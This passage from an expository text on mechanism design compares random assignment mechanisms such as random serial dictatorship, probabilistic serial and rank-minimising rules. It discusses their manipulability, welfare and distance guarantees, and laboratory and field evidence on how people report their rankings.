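The hybrid with RV is the worst of the four by degree of strategy-proofness, but second best by manipulability, after RSD. The lie that limits Adaptive Boston's degree to 1/2 can also spare an agent a 1/3 chance of getting its last choice, although the mechanism looks acceptable by degree.

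### Which measure a designer should use

The case for using manipulability as the measure is that small gains from lying may not matter. Working out a profitable lie takes effort, and Mennle and Seuken suggest that people may stay honest when they have little to gain. A limit on manipulability also protects people who are nearly indifferent between two objects, for whom the degree of strategy-proofness provides no guarantee. A hybrid with 1% of RV has the same degree as RV itself, zero, although the potential gain from lying is a hundred times smaller.

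However, agents cannot tell from a small ε when to be honest. In the example with 1% of RV, agent 1 gains from the lie whatever its utilities, so an adviser who knew the other agents' rankings could recommend it without knowing those utilities. The argument that lying takes too much effort weakens once one person has worked out a lie and told the others. If many people then lie, the low deficit is misleading, because the mechanism achieves its goal only for the submitted rankings.

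The size of ε is also hard to interpret. It is a share of the difference in utility between an agent's own first and last choices, and 1% of that difference may be trivial for a parking space but not for a home.

The degree is therefore more useful to an official who has to advise applicants, and ε to a planner who wants to know how much a goal weakens the incentive to report truthfully. A designer can also constrain both. For a fixed r, the finite test for partial strategy-proofness consists of linear inequalities in the mechanism's probabilities, so the linear program can include them alongside the limit on ε. Any optimal mechanism it finds will have a degree of at least r.

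### How much total utility a lottery can guarantee

A deficit compares a mechanism with the best outcome for a goal defined in terms of agents' rankings. Computer scientists have also asked how close a mechanism can come to the maximum sum of agents' utilities, which the designer cannot observe.

A sum of utilities depends on how they are scaled. If one agent's values could be a million times larger than everyone else's, almost all of the total would depend on that agent. Researchers therefore normalise each agent's utilities, either to run from 0 to 1 (*unit-range*) or to add up to 1 (*unit-sum*). Without normalisation, a mechanism that uses only rankings can guarantee at most 1/n of the optimum, and assigning the objects at random, ignoring the rankings, already achieves this.

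Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, proved three results that hold under either normalisation:

- RSD always achieves at least a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$ of the highest possible total.
- No mechanism that uses only rankings can guarantee a fraction of a higher order, even if it is not strategy-proof.
- No mechanism under which honesty is optimal can do so either, even if it asks for numerical values.

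**Why RSD guarantees this much.** Take unit-range utilities. For mechanisms that use rankings, the worst cases have values close to 0 or 1. Suppose the best assignment gives $k$ agents an object worth about 1. Each turn under RSD spoils this for at most two of them, the agent who chooses and the agent whose object it takes. For the first $k/4$ turns, at least $k/2$ of these agents are therefore still waiting with their object available, and the next agent to choose is one of them with probability at least $k/(2n)$. The expected total is at least about

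$$\frac{k}{4}\cdot\frac{k}{2n}=\frac{k^2}{8n}.$$

It is also at least 1, because whoever chooses first gets their favourite. The ratio of the larger of these two lower bounds to $k$ is smallest when $k$ is near $\sqrt{8n}$, where it is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

**Why rankings cannot do better.** A simplified version of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues' example has 100 agents with identical rankings. Ten flexible agents value each of the top ten objects at almost 1, and the other 90 value only the top object. The best assignment gives the top ten objects to the flexible agents, for a total value of about 10. A mechanism that uses only the rankings and treats equals equally must give everyone a 1/100 chance of each object, so the expected total is (10 × 10 + 90)/100 = 1.9. With 10,000 agents, of whom 100 are flexible and value the top 100 objects, the totals are about 100 and 2. Dropping equal treatment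 would not improve the guarantee, because the flexible agents could be the ones with the lowest chances of getting the top objects.

**Asking for values does not help.** In another example, about $\sqrt n$ special agents each have a different favourite worth 1. Every ordinary agent values one common object at 1 and each special agent's favourite at about $2/\sqrt n$. The best total is at least about $\sqrt n$. But if the mechanism gave a special agent its favourite with high probability, an ordinary agent could submit that agent's values and get an object worth more than its fair share, which is worth about $4/n$. To prevent this, the mechanism must keep each special agent's chance of getting its favourite down to order $1/\sqrt n$, so the expected total stays below a constant.

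Values do help slightly in small markets. With three agents and unit-range utilities, RSD guarantees 2/3 of the best total, and no mechanism based on rankings guarantees more. The worst case resembles Hylland and Zeckhauser's example of three jobs, where only one person likes the second job nearly as much as the first. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues raised the guarantee to 0.699 by changing what the first agent in a random order receives. If that agent reports a value of $x$ for its second choice, it gets its first, second and third choices with probabilities

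$$\frac{6-2x^3}{8},\qquad \frac{1+3x^2}{8},\qquad \frac{1-3x^2+2x^3}{8}.$$

If the agent's true value is α, its expected utility changes with $x$ at the rate $\tfrac{6}{8}x(\alpha-x)$, so reporting α is best. The next agent picks from what is left, and the last agent takes the remaining object.

### When the worst case applies

The order-√n loss occurs when even the best assignment satisfies few agents. Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2014), in *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching*, proved that if the highest possible total is ν, RSD achieves at least $\nu^2/(en)$, where n is the number of agents and e is about 2.72. If ν is half the number of agents, RSD achieves at least 18% of ν, however large the market is. If agents find each object either acceptable or not, RSD always achieves at least a third of the best total.

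The loss also depends on sharp differences in value. Suppose utility falls evenly down each agent's list, so that the $t$-th choice is worth $1-(t-1)/n$. *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money* (2011) notes that any serial dictatorship then achieves at least half the best total, because the agent who chooses in place $t$ gets its $t$-th choice or better. PS guarantees about 66% of the best total.

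*The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (2026) proves that even under the favourable assumption that all values are independent draws from one known distribution, no mechanism based on rankings can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best expected total value.

*Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2015) shows that even manipulable mechanisms cannot beat the order-√n limit in their worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no agent can gain by changing its own. Under every mechanism, total welfare in the worst equilibrium can fall short of the optimum by a factor of order √n, and RSD and PS never do worse than that order. *The Price of Anarchy of the Asymmetric One-Sided Allocation Problem* (2023) shows that PS's guarantee weakens by at most a logarithmic factor in the number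 of objects when agents want several each.

### How many people get something

When people can refuse objects, an organiser may want to serve as many people as possible. In *Size versus truthfulness in the House Allocation problem*, Krysta, Manlove and colleagues (2014) compared the number of people served with the maximum that any assignment could serve. Every efficient assignment serves at least half the maximum, and no deterministic strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee more than half. RSD guarantees about 63% of the maximum on average. In the MIT example, it fills 1.5 of a possible two rooms on average, or 75%.

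Krysta and colleagues also proved that no lottery over efficient, strategy-proof deterministic mechanisms can guarantee more than 13/18, or about 72%. It is still unknown whether any such lottery can beat RSD's 63%. A lottery that takes one non-bossy mechanism of this kind and assigns agents to its roles at random cannot, because Bade's theorem shows that the result is RSD. PS also guarantees 63%, which is the most any envy-free mechanism can guarantee.

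These figures include everyone who goes without an object, while the waste bounds of 1/6 and 1/4 from the earlier section cover only people who would accept an object that goes unused.

### When the cost is distance

Sometimes people rank objects by distance, as when families prefer nearby schools. The goal is then to minimise total travel, and geometry replaces the normalisation of utilities. *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (Charikar, Haqi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which letting people choose in turn leads to far more travel than necessary. Four people live at points 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a road, and four schools stand just to the left of 0 and at 2, 4 and 8. The best assignment has a total distance of slightly more than 1, because only the person at 1 has to travel. If people choose from left to right, the person at 1 takes the school at 2, which is slightly closer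 than the one near 0. The person at 2 then takes the school at 4, and the person at 4 takes the one at 8. The person at 8 is left with the school near 0, and the total distance is about 15.

A random order makes such cascades less likely but does not prevent them. Charikar and colleagues proved these bounds on the worst-case ratio of a mechanism's cost to the lowest possible cost.

| Mechanism | Worst-case cost as a multiple of the optimum |
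|---|---|
| RSD | between order $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ and order $n$ |
| PS | of order $(10/9)^{n/2}$ |
| Any strategy-proof mechanism, with lotteries allowed | at least $2^{c\sqrt{\log n}}$ for some constant $c>0$ |
| Any deterministic, efficient and strategy-proof mechanism | at least $2^n-1$ |
| Best known mechanism, with lotteries allowed | at most order $n^{0.79}$ |

PS's bound doubles with about every 13 additional agents. Most of the total distance under PS comes from near the end of the eating, when agents may be eating objects very far away. Stopping shortly before time 1 and completing the assignment from the shares eaten so far reduces the bound to order $n$. The mechanism in the last row also keeps the early part of RSD or PS, but it completes the assignment within clusters of nearby agents and objects. Charikar and colleagues do not show that this mechanism is strategy-proof, so the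 gap between RSD and the limit for strategy-proof mechanisms remains wide.

### Why ratios and dominance can disagree

A worst-case ratio compares a mechanism with an ideal outcome at the profile where the mechanism does worst, while dominance compares two mechanisms at the same profile, agent by agent, without adding up the agents' utilities.

If one mechanism dominates another at every profile, its worst-case ratio is at least as good, but it may be no better. In the example with 100 identical rankings, equal treatment forces RSD and PS to use the same uniform table. Both do badly there, which gives their worst-case ratios the same order of magnitude, even though every agent prefers PS in the standard four-agent profile. A designer who looked only at the √n results would see no reason to choose PS over RSD.

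A mechanism can also have a better ratio but do worse at the profiles a designer expects. PS's exponential bound for distances comes from an arrangement of people and objects constructed to produce a long cascade. A school district can check whether its own map resembles this arrangement. If it doesn't, the bound is a poor reason to reject PS.

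## Testing the choice with people and real preference data

Theory can identify who could gain by lying, but a designer choosing a mechanism also needs to know how people actually report their rankings and how much mechanisms differ in efficiency under people's true rankings. Experimenters study reporting by assigning each participant a ranking, paying them according to it and checking whether they submit it. To compare efficiency, researchers run several mechanisms on rankings that real applicants have submitted.

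### Lying under probabilistic serial

Hugh-Jones, Kurino and Vanberg (2014), in *An experimental study on the incentives of the probabilistic serial mechanism*, gave participants simple assignment problems under PS. Participants had a reason to misreport their preferences in some problems but not in others. Few misreported where doing so was an equilibrium, but a significant number did where it brought them no benefit.

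This pattern is a problem for judging PS by its degree of strategy-proofness alone. The degree measures how strong the incentive to misreport is for people who can work out their best report, but these participants mostly missed the profitable misreports. It gives no protection against pointless misreports, which can leave the person who makes them worse off. Suppose three agents all prefer a to b to c, and one of them reports b first. Under PS, that agent's lottery over (a, b, c) changes from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0, 2/3, 1/3), so the agent loses a 1/3 chance of a and gains only an extra 1/3 chance of b.

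### Equivalent mechanisms with different rates of honesty

People also lie under strategy-proof mechanisms, and how often depends on the mechanism. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proved that RSD and top trading cycles (TTC) with random endowments produce the same lottery from the same reports. Schmelzer (2017), in *Strategy-proofness of stochastic assignment mechanisms*, compared the two in an experiment with 228 participants in Berlin.

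Participants played in groups of four. Two members of each group had the ranking a, b, c, d and two had a, d, c, b, and everyone knew all four rankings. A first choice paid €10, a second €7, a third €4 and a fourth €1. Some groups submitted lists to TTC and some to RSD. In a third version, participants picked objects from sets, as they would if they took turns under RSD. Each participant chose from four sets of different sizes without knowing their place in the order, and only one of the four choices counted.

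| Mechanism | Participants | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 92 | 53% |
| RSD with submitted lists | 72 | 86% |
| RSD with choices from sets, only the choice that counted | 64 | 95% |
| RSD with choices from sets, all four choices | 64 | 78% |

The most common lie under TTC was to list the second choice first. Suppose agent 1 does this under RSD while the others are honest. The lie matters only if agent 1 picks first, because it then takes b instead of a. Its chance of a falls from 1/4 to zero, and its expected payment falls from €7 to €6.25. Against the same reports, the lie costs the same amount under TTC, so the money at stake does not explain the gap between 53% and 86%. A more likely reason is that people find it easier to see why honesty is best when they imagine a queue than a chain of trades.

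Schmelzer found that 72% of groups under RSD submitted reports that led to the highest possible total payment, compared with 39% under TTC. The losses were small, with average payments at 96% of the maximum under RSD and 94% under TTC. The design partly explains this, because when agent 1 tells the lie above and comes first, the next person takes a, so the group as a whole loses nothing.

The last two rows of the table come from the same people. They almost always chose correctly from the set that counted, but more than a fifth made at least one error across the four sets. Part of the advantage of taking turns may therefore be that each person makes only one decision. *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) reports a similar honesty rate, 98%, when participants chose in turn under serial dictatorship.

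### Whether a false report is a mistake

Experimenters who call a report false assume that people care only about the object they receive. Kloosterman and Troyan (2023) tested this assumption in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* after school officials told them that parents dislike getting a school they ranked low, whatever the school is like.

The experimenters used real goods that participants could take home, rather than assigning rankings. They first measured how much each person would pay for 20 items. Participants then ranked five of them, ranging from a backpack to a pack of pens, and received one through either RSD or the Boston mechanism. Finally, the experimenters measured again how much each person valued the item they had received.

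Under RSD, people who got their first choice valued it at $2.87 more than before, on average, while those who got their fifth choice valued it at $0.69 less. Under Boston, people who got their first choice valued it at only about $0.60 more, and the average change showed no clear decline from higher to lower choices, although rank did predict the change after controlling for risk attitudes.

If people enjoy getting what they ranked first, RSD is no longer strategy-proof for them. Someone who is sure that their favourite will be gone before their turn loses nothing by listing their second favourite first, and gains the pleasure of getting a "first choice". Only about 40% of participants ranked the goods under RSD in the order of their earlier valuations, compared with about 60% in an earlier experiment by Shengwu Li that assigned values to participants. Measurement error could also contribute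 to the gap, because someone who values two items almost equally may easily order them differently the second time. Participants were no more honest under RSD than under Boston, and the two mechanisms did equally well for them overall.

Some false reports are harder to explain in this way. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, studied highly educated applicants to real programmes that used deferred acceptance. Organisers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was optimal. Many still ranked a position without funding above a funded position in the same programme, although the funding had no conditions and nobody would publish the lists. Weaker applicants were more likely to do this. Such a report gains an applicant nothing, though it does little harm to one who has little hope of funding.

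### Parents facing the rank-minimising mechanism

Troyan described whether people would manipulate the rank-minimising mechanism as an empirical question. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, ran the first experiment on it, with 324 parents from around Colchester, England. They compared the mechanism with deferred acceptance and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA). EADA runs deferred acceptance, settles the places at schools that rejected nobody, removes those schools and their students, and repeats the process with the rest. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, but the other two are not.

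Each market had 18 people and 18 places at seven schools. Participants earned £55 for a place at their first choice, £40 for their second and £2 for their last. They knew how many places each school had, their own priority there and how many others had it as their favourite, but not the others' full rankings. Each person submitted one list. The experimenters ran six markets per mechanism and estimated the average outcomes by recombining the submitted lists into 10,000 artificial markets.

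| | Deferred acceptance | EADA | Rank-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest lists | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Average rank if everyone were honest | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.66 |
| Average rank with the submitted lists | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Participants who lost by lying | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Participants who gained by lying | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The rank-minimising mechanism still gave the best average rank, but its lead over deferred acceptance shrank from 1.06 places to 0.49. It also did better for the person with the worst result in each market, who received a school ranked 5.86 on average, compared with 6.80 under deferred acceptance.

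Under the rank-minimising mechanism, far more parents hurt themselves by lying than gained from it, although the theoretical worry is that clever participants will exploit the mechanism. Those who gained moved up 1.14 places on average, while those who lost moved down 2.43. Averaged over all participants, lying worsened the assignment by about 0.9 of a place under this mechanism, 0.5 under EADA and 0.3 under deferred acceptance. Parents lied in similar ways under all three, either ranking schools lower if they thought them out of reach or ranking popular ones higher, but deferred acceptance often produced the same assignment as the truth would have.

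Most of the parents (88%) passed a quiz on their mechanism, so misunderstanding the rules does not seem to be the main reason for lying. Across the experiment, participants who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were less likely to submit honest lists.

Freer and colleagues also ran deferred acceptance with 216 students, 22% of whom reported their preferences truthfully. The students made cruder errors than the parents. When a participant's priority guaranteed a place at their favourite school, 16 of 48 students failed to list it first, compared with 1 of 24 parents. Experiments on students may overstate how many careless errors parents would make, even if the overall rate of misreporting is similar.

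All the markets used a single set of preferences and priorities, which limits what a designer of a random assignment can conclude. The comparison with deferred acceptance is also limited, because that mechanism loses some efficiency by respecting schools' priorities. Its gap to the rank-minimising mechanism therefore reflects more than the efficiency lost to strategy-proofness. A comparison with RSD, which has no priorities to respect, would measure that loss better.

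### Honesty without strategy-proofness

Other experiments found more honesty under manipulable mechanisms. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2022) found that truthful reporting was more common under EADA than under deferred acceptance. Freer and colleagues give the rates as 67% and 44%. Participants in the 2022 experiment played 20 rounds and knew everyone's preferences, whereas the parents in Colchester played once with partial information.

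Efficiency depends heavily on how many parents submit honest lists. Freer and colleagues replaced some of the parents' EADA lists with honest ones and recalculated the results.

| Honest lists under EADA | Markets with an efficient outcome |
|---|---|
| 29% (observed) | 3% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 90% | 72% |

A mechanism that is efficient when everyone is honest can therefore lose most of this advantage even if a clear majority are.

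Featherstone and Niederle (2016), in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, found that people are honest at about the same rate when honesty is only an equilibrium as when the mechanism is strategy-proof. An earlier version of the study, *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, reports that when honesty is an equilibrium, Boston's results could dominate those of deferred acceptance in the laboratory, as theory predicts. This supports the use of rank-efficient mechanisms when people know too little about each other to find a profitable lie.

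However, the participants failed to reach equilibria that required them to lie, even in simple settings where they played repeatedly and got plenty of feedback. A designer should not rely on people reaching a sophisticated equilibrium whose outcome happens to be good.

### Gains on real rankings

Featherstone ran RSD, PS and a rank value mechanism on 900 students' rankings of 11 countries, taken from Harvard Business School's 2011 assignment of students to projects abroad. He treated the rankings as true because the school had used a version of RSD, so the results show what each mechanism could achieve if people reported honestly.

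RSD and PS produced almost identical rank distributions and very similar assignments. We would expect this from Che and Kojima's theorem about many copies of each object, since there were about 80 students per country. Replacing RSD with PS would have complicated the procedure for almost no benefit.

The rank value mechanism gave about 120 more students their first or second choice, an increase of more than 15%. Under RSD, students who choose early ignore the harm to others. Featherstone connects this with what the economists Budish and Cantillon called callousness in their work on course allocation.

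His scores probably contributed to the large gain. He assigned 100, 80 and 50 points to the first three choices, so moving one student from third to second choice added 30 points, while moving another from first to second subtracted only 20. The scores therefore favoured the measure he reported. A designer who cared mainly about first choices would have to repeat the calculation with different scores.

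In *Improving Efficiency and Equality in School Choice*, Ortega and Klein (2022) made a similar comparison for 10,131 students and 244 secondary schools in Budapest, where the authorities use deferred acceptance. The students listed only about four schools each, so Ortega and Klein also estimated complete rankings.

| | Rank-minimising | TTC | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted lists: average rank | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
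| Submitted lists: worst rank | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Submitted lists: students without a school | 2,555 | 2,508 | 2,704 |
| Estimated rankings: average rank | 2.7 | 8.9 | 12.3 |
| Estimated rankings: worst rank | 16 | 244 | 241 |

TTC is the more useful benchmark for random assignment because it is strategy-proof and efficient. Ortega and Klein argue that their conclusions about TTC also apply to RSD. On the submitted lists, the rank-minimising mechanism improves on TTC by an average of only 0.4 of a place, excluding the quarter of students who get no school.

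The much larger gap of 6.2 places depends on a statistical model that extends short lists to 244 schools. The model assumes that no student submitted a list that could never do better than some other list, and that no student lost a place they wanted to someone with lower priority. The evidence on mistakes under deferred acceptance casts doubt on the first assumption. A large difference in average rank may also correspond to a small difference in welfare, as in Nikzad's large markets.

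### Simulating one mechanism with rankings submitted to another

The Harvard and Budapest comparisons share a weakness. Applicants submitted their rankings to a strategy-proof mechanism, and might have ranked differently if they had known the organiser would use a different mechanism.

The profile in which X, Y and Z rank the objects abc, bac and acb shows how much this can matter. With honest reports, the rank-minimising mechanism gives a to X, b to Y and c to Z, for an average rank of 1.33, compared with 1.56 under RSD. A researcher who had collected these rankings under RSD would predict that switching to the rank-minimising mechanism would improve the average rank by 0.22.

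But suppose Z falsely reports a, b, c. Two assignments now minimise the sum of the reported ranks. Both give b to Y, but one gives a to X and the other gives a to Z. If the organiser tosses a coin between them, Z's chance of getting its favourite rises from 0 to 1/2, and otherwise it gets c as before. Z is better off whatever its utilities are, and neither X nor Y can then do better by changing its report. The average true rank is 1.5, so three quarters of the predicted improvement is lost.

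The organiser could not see this from the submitted rankings, which give an average of 1.67, worse than RSD's, although the true average is still slightly better than RSD's. Published statistics on first choices have the same problem, because they count what people listed first, not what they wanted most.

In this example the rank-minimising mechanism keeps a small advantage. Featherstone left open whether a rank value mechanism can have an equilibrium with a worse rank distribution than RSD's. He described the gain at Harvard as an upper bound and warned that manipulation could eliminate it.

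Ortega and Klein tried to account for manipulation in Budapest. They selected students who had a reason to lie and let up to 80% of them do so, either by moving the school they would otherwise have received to the bottom of their list or by moving their first choice there. The average rank rose only slightly, from 1.48 to at most 1.56.

The Colchester experiment suggests that this test was too gentle. At most about 41% of the simulated students lied (4,100 of 10,131), compared with 77% of the parents who faced the rank-minimising mechanism. The simulated students also followed simple rules designed to get them a better school, whereas many parents told lies that could only hurt them. Their lists raised the average rank by 0.69. The two markets differ too much to compare the sizes of the losses directly, but a simulation that includes only sensible lies will probably understate the loss.

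### Hybrids remain untested

No comparable evidence exists for the theory of hybrids. None of the 31 earlier school choice experiments that Freer and colleagues list tests a lottery between RSD and another mechanism, such as PS. The closest mechanisms in their list come from Chinese college admissions and lie between Boston and deferred acceptance, but each is a single procedure, not a lottery between two. No organisation is known to use the kind of hybrid that Mennle and Seuken proposed, and Featherstone noted in 2011 that PS itself was never seen in practice.

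An experiment could assign different mixing factors to different groups and compare how often people lie. Mennle and Seuken's calculations predict that fewer people can gain by lying as the share of RSD rises. But Schmelzer's participants reacted strongly to a difference in procedure that left their incentives unchanged. If the extra complexity of a hybrid confuses people, they could lie more often even when fewer of them can gain by it.

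### Checks before adopting a mechanism

1. **Measure the possible gain.** Run each candidate on past rankings, preferably from a strategy-proof mechanism. If RSD and PS give nearly the same table, the choice between them matters little for efficiency.
2. **Add lies and mistakes.** Change some of the rankings, include errors that help nobody, and judge the results by the original rankings. Find out how many false reports it takes to eliminate the gain.
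3. **Calculate the cost of common errors.** Work out what people lose under each mechanism if they list their second choice first or move a popular object down.
4. **Try out the form with future participants.** Give them assigned rankings and payments, and test the actual instructions. For RSD, compare submitted lists with choosing in turn.
5. **Plan how to evaluate the results.** Ask a sample of participants about their preferences separately from the assignment, with a promise that their answers cannot affect what they receive.
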